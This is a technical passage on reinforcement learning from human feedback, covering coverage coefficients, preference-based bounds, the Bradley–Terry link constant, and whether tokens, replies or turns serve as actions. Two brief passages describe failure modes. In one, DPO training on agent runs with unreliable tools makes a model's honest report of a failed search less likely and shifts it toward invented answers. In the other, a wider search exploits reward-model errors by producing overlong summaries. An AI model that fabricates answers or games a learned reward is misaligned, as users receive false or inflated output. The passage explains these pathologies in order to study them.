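C_sa(π) = max over h, s, a of  d^π_h(s, a) / d^μ_h(s, a)

Trajectory concentrability is the largest ratio over whole trajectories:

C_traj(π) = max over τ of  P^π(τ) / P^μ(τ)

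C_traj is always at least as large as C_sa. The frequency of a step is the sum of the frequencies of the trajectories that contain it, so if no trajectory is more than 10 times as common under π as in the data, no step is either.

The reverse fails badly, for example in a chain of 20 steps with one state per step and two actions, where the data policy picks actions at random and the target policy always takes the first action. Half the data take the first action at each step, so C_sa = 2. The target's trajectory has probability 2^(−20) in the data, so C_traj = 2^20 = 1,048,576. In general, if the data policy takes the target's action with probability 1/C at each step of such a chain, then C_sa = C and C_traj = C^H. Zhan and colleagues state the same gap as a proposition, but the data in their proof never contain the target's trajectory, so C_traj is infinite.

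### A guarantee for whole trajectories

Zhan and colleagues bound the loss of the pessimistic learner described in the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≤ c κ C_r √( log(N/δ) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons and c is a constant. N measures the size of the class of candidate reward functions. For a linear reward with d features, log N is of order d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The link constant κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function over all possible return gaps. With the logistic link and returns between 0 and 1, κ is 5.1.

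The coefficient C_r measures how well the compared pairs cover the target policy. Each candidate reward function estimates the return gap between two trajectories with some error. Its average error when one trajectory comes from the target policy and the other from the reference distribution is divided by its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs, and C_r is the largest such ratio in the class. It is therefore large when some reward function fits the comparisons well but is inaccurate for the target policy.

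Zhan and colleagues show that C_r is at most √C_traj if the reference distribution is the one that produced the second trajectory of each pair. If C_r equals this bound in the 20-step chain, with returns between 0 and 1, achieving a loss of ε = 0.1 would take κ²C_traj/ε² ≈ 2.7 billion comparisons, before counting c and the logarithm.

### Where step coverage fails

C_sa can't always replace C_traj in this bound, as a task with two steps and two actions shows. The second step has the same state whichever action came first, and the data contain only the trajectories (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. Reward function A gives 1 for action 0 at the first step and 1 for action 1 at the second. Reward function B gives 1 for action 1 at the first step and 1 for action 0 at the second.

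| Trajectory | Share of the data | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each step of (0, 1) occurs in half the data, so its C_sa is 2. But every trajectory in the data has a return of 1 under both functions, so each label is equally likely to favour either trajectory, and no learner can tell A from B. Any policy's returns under A and B add up to 2, while the best policy for each function has a return of 2. So any learner falls at least 1 short of the best return under one of the two functions, even with unlimited labels. If the labels were the rewards at each step instead, two trajectories would be enough to solve the task.

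This is the core of a theorem by Zhan and colleagues. For any C above 1 and any horizon of at least 2, they construct problems with C_sa at most C in which no method can guarantee an expected loss below the order of min(C − 1, 1), however many comparisons it uses.

A second theorem shows that for problems in which C_traj is at most C, the unavoidable loss is of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data has to grow with C_traj, but the proof does not fully support this. Its main construction uses data in which every trajectory takes either the first action throughout or the second action throughout, so C_sa and C_traj are equal. The same construction would therefore prove the same bound with C_sa in place of C_traj.

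### Why step coverage can be enough

Jia and colleagues assume that the return is a sum of step rewards and that one Markov policy, whose choice depends only on the current state and step, produced the data. Let f(s, a) be the error of the fitted reward at one step, and f(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma bounds the total error under any other policy π:

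E_π[ f(τ)² ] ≤ c H³ C_sa(π) E_μ[ f(τ)² ]

This is surprising at first, because large step errors can cancel within a trajectory. A small total error on the data therefore seems to reveal little about trajectories that combine the same steps differently. The proof shows that cancellation can take only a harmless form:

1. Take a state that the data visit often. Under a Markov policy, what happens after the state does not depend on how the trajectory reached it. If some routes had built up an error of +5 and others an error of −5, no single continuation could cancel both, and many data trajectories would have a large total error. So nearly all routes to the state s must have built up nearly the same error, b(s).
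2. A step from s to the next state s′ must then have an error close to b(s′) − b(s).
3. The exceptions are rare in the data. Under π, each is at most C_sa times as common, so the chance of meeting any exception in H steps is at most H·C_sa times larger.
4. On all other trajectories the step errors add up to b at the end minus b at the start. Both are zero, which leaves at most H small remainders.

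The remainders contribute a factor of H² to the squared error, and the exceptions contribute H·C_sa. The errors that are left have the same form as the reward shifts in the courier example.

The lemma does not apply to the two-step example because the second action always copies the first. Let f be the difference between A and B. The first step then has an error of +1 or −1, and the second step always cancels it. A Markov policy could not produce this pattern. If it chose both actions at random, half of its trajectories would be (0, 1) or (1, 0), which have a total error of +2 or −2. Comparisons between these two would favour (0, 1) 88% of the time under A and 12% under B.

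The proof of the lemma gives a large constant, c = 7,425, so with C_sa = 2 the factor in the 20-step chain is about 119 million, which is worse than C_traj. In such chains the lemma gives the better bound only at 29 steps or more. The lemma matters because of how its bound grows with H, and later work has reduced the factor considerably.

### From returns to comparisons

Comparisons reveal errors in the difference between two trajectories' returns. Jia and colleagues handle this by joining each pair of trajectories into one of 2H steps. The joined trajectory follows the first, goes back to the start, and then follows the second with the sign of its errors reversed, so its total error is the error in the difference. The lemma then applies to the joined trajectory.

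Let V be the largest possible return, and suppose that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. For policies π and π′, the average size of the error in the return gap between their trajectories is at most of order

H^(3/2) V e^(2V) √( C_sa log(|R|/δ) / n )

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C_sa is the larger of the two policies' coefficients. Setting π to the learned policy and π′ to the best one bounds the suboptimality. Without pessimism, the data have to cover every policy that the learner might choose.

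Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a sharper inequality, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues (2025):

( E_π[ f(τ) ] )² ≤ H C_sa(π) E_μ[ f(τ)² ]

It bounds the average error instead of the average squared error, which is enough for judging a policy's value. A closely related form has a short proof. Let g_h be the change in the expected total error once the action at step h is known, assuming that the data policy makes all later choices. Under a Markov data policy the changes at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of f(τ) is at least the sum of their mean squares. Under π, the average of g_h is at most √(C_sa − 1) times its root-mean-square size in the data. Adding up the H steps gives

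( E_π[ f(τ) ] − E_μ[ f(τ) ] )² ≤ H (C_sa(π) − 1) Var_μ( f(τ) )

In the 20-step chain, the factor on the right is 20. It cannot be smaller, because the two sides are equal when every step has the same error.

This form also improves the guarantee of Zhan and colleagues. When both trajectories are drawn independently from μ, the mean squared error in their return gap is twice the variance of f(τ). With μ as the reference distribution, C_r² is therefore at most H(C_sa − 1)/2. In the chain, this bound is 10 instead of 1,048,576, which reduces the 2.7 billion comparisons calculated earlier to about 26,000. So their theorem already gives a bound based on C_sa if one Markov policy produced the data and rewards add up over steps. The data have to cover only the target policy. In the two-step example, C_r is correctly infinite.

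### Checking how the data arose

These conditions are easy to miss in a paper, because a definition of C_sa makes sense for any dataset.

Suppose one model always takes action 0 and another always takes action 1. Both are Markov policies, but pooling equal numbers of their trajectories produces exactly the data of the two-step example. Pooling is harmless if one source covers the target policy by itself. For example, if that source supplies a tenth of the trajectories and the pairs are drawn at random, one pair in 100 compares two of its trajectories, and the theorem applies to those pairs.

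A single policy that remembers its first action and repeats it also produces the data of the two-step example. Including the history in the state makes every policy Markov, but C_sa then compares the frequencies of whole histories. In the example's data, action 1 never follows action 0, so C_sa becomes infinite. The next section applies this to language models, whose state is all the text so far.

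The theorem of Jia and colleagues assumes that both trajectories come from the same policy, but this isn't necessary. The joining argument also works with two Markov policies if the first covers π and the second covers π′. A shared distribution is also not sufficient, since both trajectories have the same distribution in the two-step example.

The two trajectories of a pair must also be independent. Suppose a random policy produces all the trajectories in the two-step task, but developers compare only trajectories with the same second action. Every trajectory is equally common and C_sa is 2, yet the second step's reward cancels from every comparison, so the developers can't learn which second action is better. Pairs that always share their first step, such as two continuations of one partial trajectory, also provide no information about that step.

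### How the error grows with the horizon

Papers measure returns on different scales, so their powers of H are not directly comparable. For most of their results, Jia and colleagues assume that the whole return lies between 0 and 1. Ren and Xie let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so the return can be as large as H. The table converts the results for numerical labels to Ren and Xie's scale and leaves out constants and logarithms.

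| Result | Return in the paper | Error in the paper | Error with returns up to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 0 to 1 | H^(3/2) √(C_sa/n) | H^(5/2) √(C_sa/n) |
| Ren and Xie, upper bound | 0 to H | H² √(C_sa/n) | H² √(C_sa/n) |
| Ren and Xie, lower bound for C_sa at most 2 | 0 to H | H²/√n | H²/√n |

Here each trajectory has one numerical label, which equals the return on average. Ren and Xie's algorithm fits step rewards whose sums match these labels. It then alternates between choosing a pessimistic value function consistent with the rewards and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values. The guarantee requires that the data cover only the best policy, that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the candidate value functions be rich enough to represent the updates.

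The lower bound holds in a chain like the one above, with deterministic transitions, one state per step and two actions. A rough calculation shows where H² comes from. Suppose each label is either 0 or H, with noise of order H. With n labels, the learner can detect a difference between two actions at one step only if the difference is larger than about H/√n. Smaller differences can lead to the wrong choice at many of the H steps, reducing the total reward by about H × H/√n = H²/√n.

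This result depends on the noise. If labels gave the exact return, the chain would have only H + 1 unknowns (a base return and one difference per step), and H + 1 suitably varied trajectories would determine them.

Ren and Xie's bounds require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to reach a loss of ε when C_sa is constant. They compare this with an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² for data with a reward label at every step, and attribute the extra factor of H to having only one label per trajectory. This compares the worst problems for each kind of label. In the chain, step labels with noise of order 1 would require only about H²/ε² trajectories, so having one label per trajectory increases the number needed by a factor of H².

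Ren and Xie's upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithms, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. If the better action at each step is unknown, there are at least 2^H candidates, so the logarithm is proportional to H. The upper bound then has an additional factor of about √H.

### The link constant

For pairwise labels, Ren and Xie replace the squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss and obtain the same leading term, H²√(C_sa/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model. They treat this model as fixed, but the constants can depend strongly on the range of returns, just as the one-step bounds depend on the range of rewards.

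For returns between 0 and V, the link constant of Zhan and colleagues is κ = 2 + e^V + e^(−V):

| Largest return V | κ | How often the best trajectory beats the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 5 | 150 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 20 | 485 million | almost always |

If every step can add 1 to the return, the range of returns V equals the horizon H, and the constant κ grows exponentially with H, as Zhan and colleagues point out. The number of comparisons in their bound grows with κ². Jia and colleagues' bound contains V e^(2V), which grows faster than the slope of the logistic function requires. The claim that comparisons need only polynomially more data in H therefore assumes that V stays fixed as H grows.

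Dividing all rewards by H keeps V at 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model this changes the assumption about labellers as well as the units. It implies that labellers prefer the best possible trajectory to the worst only 73% of the time. Anyone who uses a bound with V = 1 has to consider whether their labellers are that uncertain.

The exponential dependence, which Jia and colleagues call a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model, is a property of the worst case. Typical data can be much more informative. If the better action at each step of the 20-step chain is worth 1 more than the other, returns range from 0 to 20, but two random trajectories usually differ by only about 3. The average slope of the logistic function over random pairs is 0.11, compared with 0.000000002 at a gap of 20. A bound based on the smallest slope is calculated as if every label came from a pair with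 that largest gap.

Comparing single actions by their optimal future return can avoid the problem. The link constant κ then depends on how much one bad action can reduce the return, which may be far less than the range of returns. If one bad action reduces the return by at most 2, κ is 9.5 for any horizon. Under the soft-margin condition from the previous section, the error bound of Zhan and colleagues falls as n^(−ν/(ν+2)). This rate is 1/√n when ν = 2 and approaches 1/n when every inferior action is worse than the best by at least a fixed amount.

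### When every step must succeed

All the positive results based on C_sa also require the return to be a sum of step rewards. In some tasks, one mistake makes the whole attempt fail, as in a proof where each step has to be valid, so the return is a product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1.

For this objective, Ren and Xie prove that any learner with n labelled trajectories has, in the worst case, an expected loss of at least

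¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

although transitions are deterministic and C_sa is at most 2. With H = 20, getting the loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 trajectories, and each further step doubles this number.

A combination lock with 20 binary digits shows why. A random attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, and all failures look the same, whether 19 digits were right or none. If the label instead gave the number of correct digits, the return would be a sum, and a few dozen varied attempts would reveal the combination. With a label for every digit, one attempt would be enough, because each wrong digit has only one alternative.

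Pairwise comparisons based on success provide no more information than the outcomes of both attempts would. If both attempts fail, they have the same return, so the label is random. A labeller who can see which failed attempt came closer does provide more information, but such labels follow a different reward from the one that defines success. A formal setting therefore has to include an assumption about which reward the labels follow.

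Ren and Xie also study objectives between a plain sum and all-or-nothing success. For objectives with a suitable step-by-step structure, they bound the required data using two coefficients. The first measures how well trajectory labels distinguish different step rewards, and the second measures how well the learner's value calculations preserve those differences. The first coefficient is more than 10 million for the 20-digit lock. It can also be infinite for an ordinary sum, because reward can move between steps without changing any return, so the general theorem does not replace the separate one for sums.

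Developers sometimes create step labels by running a policy to the end from each intermediate point and recording how well it does. Jia and colleagues show that how developers turn these results into rewards matters. Suppose the first action leads to state b or c and earns nothing. In b, the two actions earn 1 and 0, and in c they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The policy goes to b and takes the worse action in either state, so its expected future return is 0 after choosing b and 1/2 after choosing c. With these expected returns as step rewards, the best route through b scores 0 + 1 = 1 and the best route through c scores 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. The learner therefore goes to c and earns 2/3, which is 1/3 less than it could have earned through b.

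Using the advantage as the reward avoids this error. The advantage is the expected return after an action minus the expected return before it. The route through b then scores 0 + 1 = 1, and the route through c scores 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function gives the same best policy as the true reward, because a new policy's total expected advantage equals its improvement over the original policy.

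This method requires restarting from intermediate points, and its estimates are useful only if the runs sometimes succeed. On the 20-digit lock, a random policy that starts with the correct first digit opens it only once in about 524,000 attempts, so almost all the labels for early steps would be zero.

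## Choosing between responses, tokens and turns as the unit of action

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 500-token answer can count as one action or as 500. The two descriptions are nearly interchangeable for a single answer. When a user or a tool replies partway through, the choice affects what the preference labels mean and what a developer can learn from them.

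### One response as a trajectory of tokens

Write the response as y = (a_1, …, a_H), where the last token marks the end of the text. The state at step h is the prompt and everything written so far, s_h = (x, a_1, …, a_{h−1}), and the action is the next token, a_h. The transition only appends the token to the text, so it is deterministic. The probability of the response is

π(y | x) = π(a_1 | s_1) π(a_2 | s_2) ⋯ π(a_H | s_H)

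and each response corresponds to exactly one trajectory.

If the last token receives a reward of r(x, y) and every other token receives 0, the return is r(x, y), so the preference probabilities, the value J(π) and the suboptimality are the same as in the one-step setting. The KL penalty is also the same, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) use this equivalence in *REBEL* to treat the whole sequence as a single option in a bandit problem. The number of options grows exponentially with response length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^2349 responses of 500 tokens.

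The equivalence also holds if tokens earn rewards along the way, provided that these add up to r(x, y).

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that developers usually fit the reward to whole responses but then optimise it with a reinforcement learning algorithm that works token by token. This mix is consistent as long as the reward arrives only at the end of the response.

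### Token steps do not improve coverage

For a chain of 20 steps, replacing C_traj by C_sa reduced the coverage constant from about a million to 2. Text offers no such saving. The state at the last step contains the prompt and every earlier token, so the last state and action together are the whole trajectory:

d^π_H(s_H, a_H) = P^π(τ)

C_sa is the largest ratio over all steps, including the last, so it is at least C_traj. It can also never be larger than C_traj, so the two are equal.

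Suppose the trained policy makes each token of some 500-token response 1.05 times as likely as the data policy does. The whole response is then 1.05^500 ≈ 4 × 10^10 times as likely, and C_sa is at least that large. A theorem stated in terms of C_sa therefore has no advantage here over one stated in terms of C_traj. When H = 500, the previous section's bound on C_r², H(C_sa − 1)/2, is about 250 times larger than C_traj.

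The equality arises because the state contains all the preceding text. A state that omits irrelevant details could have a much smaller C_sa. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5", which differ in wording but not in mathematical content. Treating such texts as the same state is valid only if neither the reward nor the data policy's later choices depend on the wording. A developer can seldom check this for ordinary prose. It is more usual to assume that the reward depends on shared features, as in the one-step analysis.

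### What tokens offer during training

The token description is useful for assigning credit to parts of a response. Let V⋆(s) be the best value of the KL-penalised objective that a policy can reach from the partial text s. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal policy π⋆ satisfies

β log( π⋆(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V⋆(s′) − V⋆(s)

where s′ is the text after adding a. The right side is a reward shift of the kind described for trajectories, with f = V⋆. Adding it up over a response gives r(x, y) − V⋆(x), and V⋆(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt. DPO, which fits these log-ratios to comparisons of whole responses, therefore also produces a reward for each token.

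For example, a summary might state two facts, each worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gets each fact right half the time, the optimal policy gets each right 73% of the time. The token that states a fact then receives a reward of log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 if the fact is right and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 if it is wrong. These log-ratios show which fact is wrong, even if the original reward came only at the end of the summary.

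Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The model gave low rewards to the tokens at both errors and gave the other tokens similar rewards. This is a qualitative result from hand-picked texts, and the researchers call for larger studies.

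They also had the model search for a high-probability response by keeping several partial texts at each step. Their theory implies that this is also a search for high reward. Keeping five texts raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 posts. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

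Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, used the token rewards for reinforcement learning. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, expects a reward at every step, but most implementations put the reward model's whole score on the last token. Zhong and colleagues first trained a model with DPO, then ran PPO with that model's log-ratios as token rewards, together with a score from a small reward model. They varied where the reward arrived and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

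| Reward given to PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Spread over every token | 27.0% |
| Collected at the end of each sentence | 23.8% |
| Collected at the last token | 21.1% |
| Spread over every token, with the total corrected to the reward model's score | 27.5% |

Standard PPO with a larger reward model reached 19.5%. In the last row of the table, the DPO rewards change only the timing of the reward and not its total, so the gain came mainly from spreading the reward out. The method also matched standard PPO with about one eighth of the data.

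These results concern how efficiently an algorithm learns from a given reward. Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner must try. With two possible tokens, 20 steps and an expert policy that gives some response a probability of at least 1/8, the number falls from 1,048,576 to 16. However, the theorem assumes that the learner receives the expert's log-probability for each token. Comparisons of whole responses do not provide that information, so the theorem compares two kinds of feedback rather than two descriptions of the same labels.

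Another guarantee in the same paper does use comparisons, but it bounds the reward of each token instead of the whole response. With token rewards between −1 and 1, the link constant for a 500-token response is about e^1000.

Other work uses token rewards inside DPO or tries to estimate them more accurately. *TGDPO* (Zhu, 2025) lets the policy depart from the reference policy by different amounts at different tokens, depending on their rewards, and reports gains over DPO of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a model to predict the final reward from a partial response. The predictions are much more accurate when the model's input includes other responses to the same prompt and their rewards.

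### Conversations in which the user reacts

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) makes each complete reply an action in order to represent users who react to replies. The state is the transcript so far, and the reward comes at the end of the conversation. The user determines the transitions, so they are random, unlike the transitions between tokens.

Their method, REFUEL, avoids the mismatch described earlier, in which another model wrote the assistant's previous turns:

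1. The current policy converses with a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The learner returns to a randomly chosen turn, generates a different reply and continues from there to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. The learner adjusts the policy so that the difference between the log-ratios of the two replies matches the difference in scores.

The individual scores are noisy, but minimising squared error moves the method's estimate towards the average difference. This estimate measures how much better one reply is than the other when later turns are included.

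Several baselines used the same loss, so it is possible to separate the effects of the transcripts and of the turns trained. The figures are win rates against the starting model, averaged over five turns:

| Source of the earlier turns | Training on the last reply only | Training on replies at any turn |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Current policy | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change adds about 2.5 points. With 500 test conversations, the standard error of a win rate at a single turn is about 2.2 points, so the pattern is more convincing than any single difference. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did better than a 70-billion-parameter one at the fourth and fifth turns, but much worse at the first (55.2% against 70.4%). The larger model also simulated the user, so the results may not hold with real people.

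Gao and colleagues call returning to an earlier turn trivial for text, because one only has to feed the partial conversation back to the model. This resets the model, but a human user cannot forget the first continuation, so in practice the method needs a simulated user.

Treating each turn as an action does not solve the coverage problem either. The last transcript and reply contain the whole conversation, so C_sa again equals C_traj. Given the preceding text, the user's messages have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel from the ratio. The ratios for the model's replies multiply. If each of five replies is 10 times as likely as before, the conversation is 100,000 times as likely. In a second experiment, the trained models had KL divergences of 15.9 to 121.7 from the reference. Since the divergence is an average log-ratio, the largest ratio for each model must be at least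 e^15.9, or about 8 million.

#### Comparing whole conversations

Labels on single replies can miss later effects, such as the benefit of a clarifying question or of a seller's high opening price. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses comparisons between complete conversations that start from the same context.

MTPO does not assume a reward. It extends the search for a von Neumann winner to conversations of several turns, with a KL penalty. It scores a reply by how often the finished conversation would beat a whole conversation generated by the current policy. That second conversation starts from the beginning rather than from the same intermediate turn, so the policy also has to do well against conversations whose earlier turns were different.

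Lang and colleagues tested this on a simulated lesson, in which a teacher model is not told whether the student prefers discussion, lectures or practical work. A larger language model supplied the preference labels. With 3-billion-parameter models, the policy trained using a reward model fitted to whole lessons beat the policy trained on single-turn labels in 82% of comparisons. MTPO's best variant beat that whole-lesson policy in 86%. With 770-million-parameter models, the figures were 55% and 71%.

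They also tried playing out both candidate replies before labelling them, so the judge had the information that single-turn labels lack. With the smaller models, training on whole lessons still won 59% of comparisons against this approach. One likely reason is that the labels are based on how the old policy would have continued, so they become out of date as the policy changes. The students and judges were all language models, so the experiment supports the choice of unit but doesn't show how large the benefit would be for real students.

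In another task, a car dealer had to maximise the sale price, and the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model and 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the true price. The method with the fitted reward model scored lower than MTPO even though its assumption about the labels was correct. Lang and colleagues suggest that the preference model may generalise better than the reward model.

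### Agents and unpredictable tools

An agent's trajectory alternates between its actions, such as commands, and what the environment returns. According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), such trajectories often contain 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. Over 100,000 tokens written by the agent, a ratio of only 1.0005 per token would multiply to 5 × 10^21. *Divergent Paths* learns a representation that separates runs heading for success on a task from those heading for failure, instead of trying to match trajectories token by token. This is one way to drop irrelevant detail from the state.

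*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides a benchmark of preferences between whole trajectories with several turns and tools. It suggests using these preference pairs to train reward models or judges, to select the best of several runs, and to train an agent directly with DPO, which requires an extra assumption.

The log-ratios in DPO add up to the return minus V⋆(x) only when transitions are deterministic. Zhong and colleagues derive the general formula:

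Σ β log( π⋆(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) = R(τ) − V⋆(s_1) − luck

where luck is the sum, over the steps, of V⋆ at the state that actually followed minus its expected value before the environment responded.

Suppose an agent runs a search that returns a useful page half the time and times out otherwise. It then writes a good answer, worth 3, if it got the page, or reports that the search failed, worth 0, if it didn't. If the reference policy already does the best thing in both cases, it needs no change, so all the log-ratios of the optimal policy are 0. The formula gives the same result. V⋆ is 1.5 before the search and luck is +1.5 or −1.5, so the two cases give 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and 0 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 0.

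A labeller who compares the two runs by their returns will prefer the successful one 95% of the time, but DPO at the optimal policy predicts 50%. Training can reduce the loss by making the honest report of a time-out less likely, which moves probability to other responses, such as an invented answer. A separate reward model can score the transcripts 3 and 0 without this problem, because reinforcement learning then averages over the tool's results.

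DPO would be correct if labellers ignored luck and judged only the agent's decisions, as in the regret model of Knox and colleagues. A paper that applies DPO to agents should therefore state whether it assumes this. But luck should count when selecting the best of several finished runs, since the user receives the outcome.

### Evaluators whose state changes

The transcript may still omit something that affects the label. A user who has received two wrong answers may dislike a third reply that they would have welcomed at the start. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model such cases by giving the evaluator an internal state that the learner only partly observes. The evaluator may give feedback during the interaction as well as at the end. This state changes as the conversation proceeds, whereas the hidden context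 discussed earlier could be a fixed property of the labeller.

Putting the whole history in the state would capture any effect that earlier events have on the evaluator, but it ignores useful structure. For example, ten replies that are each right or wrong have 1,024 possible histories, but three internal states are enough if the evaluator's patience depends only on whether there have been no errors, one error, or more than one. Kausik and colleagues prove that, when the feedback is numerical, methods that use this structure improve on simply summarising the history.

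Kausik and colleagues show that naively converting a method for ratings into one for pairwise comparisons can fail, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They provide a conversion that avoids this. In a formal setting with a changing evaluator, a guarantee proved for ratings therefore needs further argument before it applies to comparisons.

### Labels on single reasoning steps

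A label on a finished solution may contain very little information about its early steps. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier state by a factor η below 1. A state k steps before the end then contributes a signal of about Δ²η^k per labelled run, where Δ² is the signal without any blurring. With n runs, the total signal falls to 1 at

k = log(nΔ²) / log(1/η)

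which is the critical horizon. For n = 10,000 and Δ² = 0.2, it is 47 steps at η = 0.85 and 72 at η = 0.90. Doubling the number of runs at η = 0.85 adds only about four steps.

Appending a token is deterministic, but the blurring still occurs because the policy chooses its continuations at random and different texts can lead to the same intermediate result. Generating several continuations in parallel helps, but if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them are no more useful than 10 independent ones.

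This seems to conflict with Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcome labels can be nearly as good as step labels. Emadi notes that the theorem needs bounded concentrability, whereas in this setting concentrability grows exponentially with the horizon. The same problem may arise whenever the state contains all the text, because C_sa then equals C_traj.

Labelling intermediate steps reduces the number of steps the signal must pass through. If every step degrades the signal equally, evenly spaced labels are best for the step that is hardest to evaluate. The number of labels must grow almost in proportion to the length of the solution to keep the data requirement from growing exponentially.

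Developers also have to decide whether a step label means that the step is valid or that it makes a correct solution more likely. These can differ, since restating the problem is valid but achieves nothing. Validity labels should not simply be added up, because a ten-step solution with one error would then score nine and a correct five-step solution only five. In a larger example from Emadi, each of 100 steps is valid with probability 0.99, so solutions have 99 valid steps on average, but only 37% are entirely valid.

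Adding logarithms avoids the problem because the return is again a sum. If p_h is the probability that step h is valid given that the earlier steps are valid, then Σ log p_h is the log-probability that the whole solution is valid. The range of this return can be very large when some p_h is close to 0.

### A procedure for choosing the setting

1. List everything that responds between the first prompt and the label. If nothing does, use the one-step setting for the data, the labels and the guarantee.
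2. If a user or tool responds, treat each turn as an action. The one-step setting remains suitable for judging the next reply to a given transcript, but the transcripts should then come from conversations with the current policy.
3. Attach the label to what the labeller saw. A comparison of two lessons is a label on two trajectories, and a comparison of two replies needs an assumption about how far ahead the labeller looked.
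4. Decide whether luck counts. If it does, do not assume that DPO's log-ratios represent the return.
5. Check whether the judgement depends on anything that changes during the interaction but is missing from the transcript. If so, add it to the state or model it as hidden.
6. Calculate coverage over all the text that the policy writes. Splitting that text into smaller actions does not improve it.
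7. Choose the unit for training separately. Token rewards can speed up learning in any of these settings, provided that they leave the total reward of each trajectory unchanged or shift it only by a constant for each starting state.

### Three worked cases

#### A summary

Suppose a model summarises a forum post, and labellers compare two summaries of the same post. The model receives no response before the labellers choose, so the post is the prompt x, the whole summary is the action y, and suboptimality in r(x, y) measures success. A ratio of 1.05 per token compounds to only about 11 over 50 tokens, so coverage is a much smaller problem than for long answers.

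The developer can still train with token rewards. The safest version, in the last row of Zhong and colleagues' results, corrects the last token's reward so that the total remains r(x, y). The developer can then state the formal guarantee without mentioning tokens.

#### A tutoring dialogue

A tutor can begin with a lecture or ask how the student likes to learn. Suppose half the students prefer lectures and half prefer discussion. A lesson is worth 6 in the style the student prefers and 0 in the other. Asking first subtracts 1 but always leads to the preferred style, so it is worth 5 on average, while beginning with a lecture is worth 3.

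A labeller who considers only the first message sees a penalty of 1 for asking and 0 for lecturing, and prefers the lecture 73% of the time. Over a complete lesson, asking scores 5, while the lecture scores 6 half the time and 0 otherwise. A labeller who compares complete lessons therefore prefers asking with probability ½σ(5 − 6) + ½σ(5 − 0) = 0.63. The developer should make each message an action and compare whole lessons.

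Both lessons in a pair should involve the same kind of student. Otherwise the label partly depends on which tutor had the easier student, and the policy cannot control that. If students judge the lessons themselves, the state may also need to include their patience.

#### A coding agent

When an agent has to fix a bug, the state is the bug report, the contents of the repository and the transcript so far, and the action is one command, edit or message. Test results and network services determine the transitions. Labellers compare two complete runs that started from the same copy of the repository.

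A test that fails at random, or a package server that is briefly unavailable, can determine which run looks better. If the labels should reflect the quality of the final code, the developer can rerun the tests several times on both versions before anyone compares them. This removes luck from the final check but not from earlier in the run, so a reward model with reinforcement learning is safer than DPO on whole trajectories.

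Suppose runs last 60 steps, with 10,000 labelled runs and the values Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85 from Emadi's example. The critical horizon is 47 steps, so the final label doesn't reach roughly the first 13. A reliable check at step 30 would bring every step within 30 steps of a label. The existing tests may not be reliable at that point, because an incomplete but correct fix can temporarily break them. The developer may need a person to judge whether the agent has found the cause of the bug.
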